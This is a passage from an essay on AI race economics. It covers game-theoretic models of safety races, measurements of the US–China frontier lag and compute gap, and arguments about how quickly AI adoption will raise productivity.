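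*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to improve their AI, from pausing to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI exceeds the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the size of the gap. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

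If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can sustain a pattern of pacing, in which the leader stops at some distance above the safety threshold and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up, while firms that are level with each other pause together if they are not too far above the threshold. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing remains possible even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

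This result is very different from Armstrong's, in which tied teams undercut each other until no safety is left. The firms here can watch each other and respond, so neither gains much by speeding up briefly. Fudenberg and Koh show that this advantage disappears as observation gets worse. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. They model profit-seeking companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

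### When followers share in the gains

A winner can reduce the value of winning by sharing the gains. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this, along with joint projects and building trust, to lower enmity. Their formula includes sharing in a crude form, since a loser gets 1 − *e* of the value of a success. But the formula assumes that the winner will share, and a government that feared domination would want some reason to believe that.

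*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can hold without an outside enforcer. But when the rewards of technological pre-eminence are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within certain limits.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines a more radical kind of sharing and quantifies the prize. In the model, three AI companies choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, from the point when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it outperforms human scientists in every field. Gan takes the probability of catastrophe at full speed, 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and fits the model so that racing companies use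 half of their computing power for capability research.

In the model, three companies deciding together would accept another month of delay if it reduced the accumulated danger by at least 0.25%. A company deciding alone requires a reduction of 8.3%. Most of that, 7.5 percentage points, comes from its fear of losing the commercial prize. Another 0.5 points come from ignoring the danger it imposes on the other two companies, and 0.25 points reflect its preference for earlier profits.

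In the model's basic case, the prize makes up half of everything the three companies stand to gain. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the prize makes up only a quarter, the chance falls to 49%, and if it makes up three quarters, the chance rises to 81%. If speed had no effect on who got the prize, the chance would be 12%. Under a common limit on research, it would be 6%, and the companies would take 69 months to finish. Halving the prize's share therefore lowers the risk considerably, but leaves it about eight times as high as under the common limit.

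Removing the contest for the prize narrows the gap between racing and the common limit under both of Gan's assumptions about full-speed risk, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which is used. Setting that risk to 25% lowers the share of the gap closed from 91% to 69%. The contest explains less than half of the gap when its effect is averaged over the two possible orders of removing it and removing the neglect of others' danger. Gan presents the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates.

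The prize in Gan's model is also commercial leadership, not national power. If the companies set the pace, persuading governments that the prize is small would leave most of the race pressure in this model in place. Restraint by one company doesn't help much either. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common limit, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%.

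In the more radical form of sharing, every company publishes its findings on capabilities immediately. All three then work from the same frontier, so each company's research moves everyone forward and nobody can get ahead. Each company therefore takes into account all the danger its own work adds, and they slow to the coordinated pace without any rule. But Gan admits that real releases come late, that companies keep some research to themselves, and that foreign rivals would read the publications too. Any delay gives the discoverer a head start, which brings back part of the contest.

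Gan's companies are safest when perfect copying keeps them as close as possible, whereas closeness makes Armstrong's teams less safe. The results differ because a team in Armstrong's model can give up a little safety to win a prize it keeps, while a company that must publish at once gains no lasting advantage. The dangerous region lies between these extremes, where rivals copy fast enough to stay close but slowly enough that a lead of a few months is worth having. The AI industry of 2026 looks much more like this middle case than either extreme.

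### What the models take for granted

In some race models, the value of winning has no effect on safety, but only because the payoffs leave out the risk of disaster. For example, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Since disaster isn't part of this calculation, any country that slows down for safety is worse off. The size of the multiple, which represents rivalry, makes no difference, because a country can't lower its rival's capability by holding back.

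The other models do include a loss from disaster, and in all of them a larger prize never makes a race safer. This follows largely from how the models are built, since a player that loses nothing by coming second has no reason to hurry. The useful results are the size of the effect and the exceptions to it, such as the tied race in which a smaller prize has no effect on safety. None of the models includes an economy in which a technology spreads, so they can't be used to determine whether winning at AI is worth 0.9 or 0.1, and the diffusion view is a claim about that value.

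Nearly all of these models also assume that safety reduces speed, and in Armstrong's model it does so one for one. Such a model cannot represent Klaassen and McDonald's suggestion that trustworthy AI spreads faster, because more safety can only lower a team's score. The models can therefore support premise 5, but they give no evidence on premise 6, the claim that restraint slows the frontier more than it slows adoption.

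The players are also simpler than the real ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a contest between two identical powers, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also take part. Roussel and colleagues add that a government facing an election every four years may act against the country's long-term interests. Their model also requires only a state's *belief* about how much harm losing control would do, and two states could hold very different beliefs.

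Players may not work out the equilibrium, either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose in each round between a safe move, which advances a company one step, and an unsafe move, which advances it one and a half. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the company in front takes a prize of 100. Unsafe moves raise the chance of a setback that wipes out everything the company has earned. In a ten-round race, a company could earn at most 24 from the rounds themselves, so the prize would far exceed its other earnings. Even so, people playing the game varied more in their behaviour than frontier language models, which tended towards extreme policies. The setback hits only the company that took the risk, so the game offers little evidence about a disaster that would harm everyone.

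For the diffusion view, perhaps the most important assumption in these models is that the race has a finish line. Armstrong's race ends when somebody builds the first AI, and Roussel and colleagues note that theirs stops when one state reaches superintelligence, although the loser might carry on. Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closest to Ding's marathon, because firms earn profits throughout and none ever wins outright. The firms still race when they think the danger is low, because at every moment each earns more by being ahead.

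## How long a frontier lead lasts and what it buys

Premise 4, that being first at the frontier adds little to a country's adoption, depends on how long rivals take to match the leader's model and how many users would notice the difference. Both are easier to measure for AI than they were for steam engines.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually express a lead as a delay, meaning the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best. Measuring it requires a single scale for models that do well on different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, adapted its scale from exam statistics. CAISI's method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of solving the task is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). On the scale CAISI reports, every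 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure).

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had yet evaluated. It scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of completing a task are about 13 times those of DeepSeek's model, but how much this raises the success rate depends on the task. GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time on tasks where DeepSeek's model succeeds 90% of the time, and about 40% of the time on tasks where DeepSeek's model succeeds 5% of the time. CAISI's results roughly fit this pattern. The two models scored within three percentage points of each other on three mathematics competitions, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%.

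CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag looked like two months. *How far behind are open models?* similarly reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to six months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, even without meaning to, so the private figures are probably more accurate.

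Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and up to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points. A lag of only a few months can still be a large gap in points if the leader has just made a jump. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI from August 2025 until the spring of 2026 to cover.

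Percentages are a worse measure of the gap. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" by March. That figure comes from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, on which the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464. The zero on that scale is arbitrary, so the percentage means very little. The 39-point difference is still informative, because it means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This suggests that people chatting with the two models would hardly be able to tell which was ahead.

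Recent estimates of China's lag behind the US are fairly close together. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had declared the gap closed in July, when Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the best American models at front-end coding, including web page design. But the British and American testing institutes found its hacking skills well below those of the latest frontier models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

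A single American model stays ahead of its Chinese rivals for about half a year, but the United States as a country has been ahead for more than three years.

### How followers catch up

A follower can learn a lot by watching the leader, as DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's o1 showed, and published research fills in details. Knowledge no longer flows mainly from the United States to China. China produces more AI publications and patents than any other country, according to the same Stanford report, cited in Rogelberg (2026), *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*.

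A lab gains more from an open-weight model than from a paper, because it can download the model and build on it. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so open weights mostly help Chinese labs learn from one another. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a "rotating cast of dozens" of capable Chinese labs, against three American champions. If one Chinese lab stumbles, another can continue from its last release.

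Followers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. The results might support it, since a distilled model learns only from the outputs it is trained on, and companies try to stop their public models from helping with attacks. But a lab that had put less work into hacking would get the same results. Distillation brings a follower closer to the leader but not past it, and it yields less if the leader slows down. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists an American crackdown on distillation among the reasons China's lag could grow to as much as nine months.

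Researchers' moves between countries have mostly favoured the leader. Wang says many Chinese researchers go to American labs for the pay, computing power and colleagues. Rogelberg reports that the flow of AI experts to the United States has slowed to a trickle. That should help China, though the evidence covers where people settle and not how much know-how they take with them.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a firm that waits seven months pays less than a quarter as much for the same performance. The rate varies widely between benchmarks. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, a 750-fold drop, compared with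 about 47-fold at the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

Falling prices reduce the value of having been first to any particular capability, but they don't close the gap at the frontier, because the leader's costs fall too. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, so a capability that only one company sells today may run on an office computer a year later.

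### What slows them down

The largest American advantage is in computing capacity, or compute, which can't leak the way ideas do because chips have to be manufactured. Wang estimates that the US has roughly seven times as much compute as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine times.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They inferred which chips were there from Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that the site can do the work of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus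 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate and about eight times as much as the top of the range. Few other Chinese sites are likely to be as large as Horinger.

China's bottleneck is chips, not electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a Chinese power boom that could help narrow the gap, but the power is useful only if China has chips to run on it. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, and blame export controls for limiting its ability to catch up. The lead therefore depends partly on policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself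 until 2028 or 2029.

Falling costs may partly explain why China is only months behind with a ninth of the compute. If prices fall 13-fold a year because models need less compute for the same work, then after about ten months a country with a ninth of the compute can do as much work at a given level of capability as its rival could at the start. This calculation is crude because prices also reflect chip costs and profit margins, but the result is of the same order as the measured lag.

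Compute is hard to fit into the diffusion view because it helps a country both to lead at the frontier and to adopt AI widely. Parrack points out that more compute means more AI researchers and parallel experiments, and also more AI workers across the economy. If AI agents come to do a large share of a country's work, the number it can run will limit adoption, and a lead in compute will also be a lead in adoption. Ding could reasonably answer that data centres are infrastructure for diffusion, like power stations. His general theory would then still hold, but premise 4 would look weaker, since the same investment that puts a country first at the frontier would also help it to spread AI.

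### Who needs the fastest car

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, doubts that the AI race has a finish line. In September 2026 he asked Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, to imagine AI companies building faster and faster cars. Racing drivers care whether a car can go 500 miles per hour instead of 400, but speeds above 100 are irrelevant to everyone else, so the race is "for a smaller and smaller segment that needs the very best". He put this as an open question and made exceptions for cybersecurity, military espionage and some cutting-edge research. He also granted that where the winning companies are located determines who gets rich from owning them.

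Furman also argues that AI chatbots lock users in less than Facebook did. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, so the early leader kept its users. Someone who uses ChatGPT loses nothing if a friend uses Claude, and switching between them is fairly easy. Investors have valued the AI companies on the assumption that the winner will take most of the market, which Furman thinks is far from certain.

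Easy switching makes a lead less permanent, but it could also push companies to race harder, because customers who can change models in an afternoon will move to whichever is best that month.

The car analogy works for tasks that older models already do well, such as drafting a letter or summarising a report. On CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, the follower already scores close to 100%. The analogy works badly for tasks that only the newest models can do at all. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new Claude Fable 5.2. Its previous model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each reached about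 21%.

If the odds of success rose at a steady rate over those 13 months, a model seven months behind the best would complete about one project in ten, compared with four in ten for the leader. A failed project often leaves the client with something they can't use, so the latest model is worth a great deal to a firm that buys this kind of work.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new capability raises national output by 2% once firms use it fully. A country that gets it seven months late because it lags at the frontier loses about 1.2% of one year's output, while a country that takes five years longer to put it to use loses 10%. The loss from the frontier lag is much smaller in this example, but it recurs with every new capability, and it would grow if models improved faster or if an early start helped the leader pull further ahead. It would also matter more relative to slow adoption if firms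 could hand whole projects to an AI without reorganising first, because differences in adoption time would then shrink to months as well.

### Relying on other people's models

Furman says that Europe has an "OK" frontier model but is not in the running, and that nobody else outside the United States and China has one. Most countries will therefore adopt AI built abroad, and the history of American manufacturing suggests that this can work. China's push to adopt AI also relies partly on cheap open models that JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls "good enough". Chan traces the Chinese emphasis on adoption partly to a shortage of compute and capital, so it doesn't come purely from a judgement that the frontier matters less.

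A buyer keeps a machine tool after the sale, but when a model runs in the seller's data centre, the seller or its government can end access, raise the price or change the terms. Switching providers offers less protection than Furman's example implies if all the alternatives are American. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The more thoroughly a country has adopted a foreign model, the more it has to lose, so following the diffusion view's advice increases the potential harm from this dependence.

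A country that loses access to the best American model can fall back on an open-weight model, which it can run itself and nobody can switch off. If the open-weight model is four months behind, as in Epoch AI's 2026 figures, a cut-off would set the country back by a few months. That would be serious for firms whose projects need the newest model, but a nuisance for most others.

The fallback has weaknesses. It needs spare chips, which will probably be American designs because Huawei reportedly has none to export (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). It also relies on Chinese companies continuing to give their best models away. JPMorganChase expects China to gain geopolitical leverage and influence over standards by becoming the preferred supplier in much of the developing world. Anthropic, which competes with those suppliers, warns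 that authoritarian governments would then shape the rules for AI. A government can keep a model it has downloaded whatever happens in Beijing, but it would still need a supplier for newer models.

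## Whether advanced AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies

A half-year lead at the frontier matters little if countries need a decade or more to put a new capability to work, but much more if they need only a year. Premise 2 of the diffusion argument is that adoption is slow, and premise 3 is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computers. Both premises rely on economic history, so the argument weakens if AI lacks whatever made earlier technologies spread slowly.

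### Why electricity and computers took decades

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. Nearly 40 years passed before electricity clearly raised productivity, according to the economic historian Paul David, whose research Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1900 and about half by 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast over the next decade.

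Some of this delay made business sense, because an owner with a working steam engine and a sound building had little reason to scrap either. But owners also didn't know how to organise an electric factory. They had to work out new layouts by trial and error in each industry, and then hire and train people differently, because the redesigned factories gave workers more autonomy.

Computers were also slow to raise productivity. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, then by nearly 3% for about ten years, and then slowed again. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an article by the Stanford economist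 Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over that period, the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

Statistics somewhat exaggerate the delay. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on the "productivity J-curve", which comes from investment that statisticians don't count. For example, a firm's 100 workers might make $10 million of goods a year. For one year, five of them stop making goods to redesign how the firm works. Output falls to $9.5 million, and measured productivity falls by 5%, because the statistics count the five workers' hours but not the procedures they produced. If those procedures then raise output to $11 million, measured productivity rises by 16%, although the true gain is 10%. Weak early productivity figures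 could therefore mean either that firms are investing heavily in a technology or that it isn't much use.

### The case that AI will follow the same path

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, and they expect it to change a great deal. They divide its progress into four stages, which Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate with software. The invention is the large language model, and the product is a code editor with a model built in. In early adoption, people use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation, the last stage, might bring software tailored to each user. New models can arrive every few months, but the changes in organisations, habits and laws that make up the last stage take much longer.

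A product has to be reliable as well as capable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, took only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to beat any human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because they couldn't safely learn by crashing.

Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the company Epic, shows why buyers are cautious. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis,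 so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. These examples are good evidence about medicine and criminal justice but weaker evidence about office work, where a mistake usually does less harm and a person can correct it.

Even in offices, much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system can't read it. Each firm has to learn for itself how to use AI, and privacy rules limit how far firms can pool what they learn. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI often speeds up steps that weren't the bottleneck. Earlier waves of software had already made those steps efficient, and the remaining obstacles are often regulations or institutions. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

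The argument for slow diffusion doesn't require AI progress to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor write that GPT-5's disappointing reception should not have persuaded people of their thesis, and that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't turn people against it. This makes the thesis hard to test against news about models. They admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

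The thesis also applies more to benefits than to harms. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, point out that an attacker can cause damage without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that a production process that needs every step to work gains little when AI improves one step, but can fail completely when someone uses AI to break one. AI could therefore be dangerous even in years when it adds little to national income, so slow adoption is no reason to skip safety testing.

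### What could make AI spread faster

Factories that switched to electricity needed wiring, new machines and eventually new buildings. Most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, so they need almost no new equipment to use AI. The expensive equipment is in data centres that a few companies build for everyone.

Early figures fit this account. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, compared with 20% using personal computers three years after they went on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that PCs were expensive and that people used them for more hours, so AI may have spread more slowly when measured by intensity of use. The point about intensity is a good one, but the point about price supports their critics, since AI's low price is one of the main reasons to expect faster adoption. In the newsletter, Narayanan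 and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made adoption "slightly faster".

Unlike the dynamo, AI can also help with its own adoption. An AI agent can write the code that connects a model to a firm's records, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions. It is unclear how much of this work AI can do. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models.

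In a May 2026 demonstration, Google reported that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had published neither the code nor the logs, but they still counted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The agents seem to have built the system after people did much of the work of specifying it. Specifying what is needed is also the hard part of reorganising a firm, especially when nobody has written down how the firm works.

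The most serious challenge to premise 2 is that AI might replace workers outright. A firm has to redesign jobs around a new tool, but it could give an AI worker a job much as it gives one to a freelancer. The rapid progress of AI agents on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects makes this less hypothetical. New firms could also staff themselves largely with AI from the start and take customers from older firms that were slow to change. Licences, liability and customers' trust would still protect many older firms, but competition from newcomers would make it expensive to put off adopting AI.

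This possibility also weakens premise 3. If AI itself supplied the further inventions that adopters of electricity had to make, electricity would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. A country's labour force would also no longer depend on its population. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth. The number of human workers grows by perhaps 1% a year, whereas an economy could add machines as fast as it was willing to reinvest its output.

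Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep finding work to do. When a task is automated, its price falls, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, some of them new. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that checking the AI's work might remain a human task. Even if AI did 99% of the execution, growth would depend on how quickly people could verify the results.

### Growth with and without bottlenecks

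In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to calculate how much such remaining tasks matter by treating the economy as a set of tasks that people or machines can perform. Their results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis would still need nurses.

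Suppose that machines take over tasks accounting for a share *s* of GDP and perform them in unlimited quantities, while nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If *s* is one third and σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1.5. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at about a third.

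| Work that machines do in unlimited quantities | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.7% more output | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 14% | 50% | 238% |

They think σ is about 0.3, which puts the gain from automating all cognitive work at less than 20%. The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats displaced workers as idle. Output would rise further if those workers moved into nursing, building and other jobs that machines couldn't do.

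Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread, including into research. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always needed people, incomes in this simulation would become infinite before 2060, which is impossible in a real economy.

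Explosive growth depends on a feedback loop in which more output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines raise output. Jones and Tonetti reduce this loop to a single number, and growth explodes if it exceeds 1. They get 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for the historical pattern, which is surprisingly close to the threshold. In the simulation of the historical pattern, however, the different long-run outcomes look the same for the next 75 years.

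Jones and Tonetti's study of the past supports the diffusion view more than either forecast does. They estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for additional tasks, the country would have lost 87% of its growth by 2023 in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and capital don't explain. So most of that growth depended on using machines for more tasks. This isn't quite the same as Ding's claim, which concerns how widely a country's firms use a technology, and better machines often make new uses possible. The estimate is also rough, because Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

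By contrast, in a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation includes two kinds of feedback: research in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

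Although their forecasts differ, both papers therefore imply that growth explodes if machines take over the last tasks quickly and stays moderate if they don't. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement mainly to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. Past automation supports the economists' view, because every earlier wave left plenty of essential work for people, but no earlier technology was a candidate for doing all of that work.

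Growth models tend to leave out the slow step that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), links spending on chips and research to the share of tasks that AI can automate, and then to output. It includes the cost of expanding physical capital quickly, which slows the building of data centres and factories. But it uses a simple rule based on computing power to determine when tasks are automated, a simplification its developers list as a limitation. The model has no obvious way to represent a firm that has enough compute but hasn't worked out how to use it.

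Forecasts for the nearer future are mostly modest. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts the gain at 0.7 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026, including 69 leading economists, smaller groups of AI specialists and proven forecasters, and about 400 ordinary Americans. The median forecast in every group was American economic growth of about 2.5% a year, compared with official forecasts of around 2%. The experts expected growth of around 4% if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, but most did not expect explosive growth even then.

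### Access, use and gain

People confuse three quantities when they argue about whether AI is spreading quickly. Access is how many people can use it, use is how much of their work they do with it, and gain is how much more they produce as a result.

Access has grown very fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later, and took this as a sign that it had run out of curious early users. Growth later sped up, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

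In the best early measurement, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this second figure as evidence for slow diffusion. But use of the reasoning models rose sharply within weeks once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This suggests the opposite, because the product change raised use without users having to change their habits.

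Professionals have been selective about how they use AI. Most American doctors use it, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. About 12% consulted a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives may not know about all the AI use in their firms, because some employees use it without telling their managers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls these employees "secret cyborgs". If they spend the time they save on something other than work, neither the firm nor the national statistics will record a gain.

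Controlled studies measure gains more directly, and their results vary with the worker and the task. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and novices gained the most. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so this result is weak evidence about their effect in 2026. METR ran a similar trial with newer tools and saw signs of a speed-up, but couldn't measure it reliably because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

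AI's effect on national productivity depends on both the gain per hour of use and the share of working hours in which people use it. Researchers estimated that AI use in August 2024 had raised American labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%, which amounts to assuming that people produced 25% more in the hours when they used it. With that gain, AI would add a percentage point to annual productivity growth only if its share of all working hours rose by four percentage points every year. Agents complicate this calculation because they can work unattended. If an employee gives an agent ten minutes of instructions and it works through the night, a survey of working hours will record only ten minutes of use. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of the work agents do, though they remain a good measure of AI used as a tool.

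U.S. productivity growth was strong before AI could plausibly have caused it. Batten calculated in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that output per hour had grown by 2.7% a year since the start of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Even the highest estimate of AI's contribution as of August 2024 works out to only about half a percentage point a year since that release. Early 2026 wasn't much of a turning point, although the newsletter Exponential View (2026) called it an "inflection point" and quoted Brynjolfsson's estimate that productivity was rising by roughly 2.7%. That rate is the same as Batten's average since 2023, when far fewer people used AI at work.

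Part of the improvement came from revised data. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of labour productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, because it found that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it first estimated. Its estimate of output through the third quarter of 2025 did not change. AI would lead to fewer hours for the same output, but so can a slow-growing labour force.

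The latest figures don't show an acceleration either. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, though the comparison is a little unfair because the third quarter of 2025 was exceptionally strong. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports annualised growth of 3.6% for the latest quarter alone, but only 0.3% in manufacturing. The economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attributed the year's strong productivity to robust spending and weak hiring, and did not mention AI.

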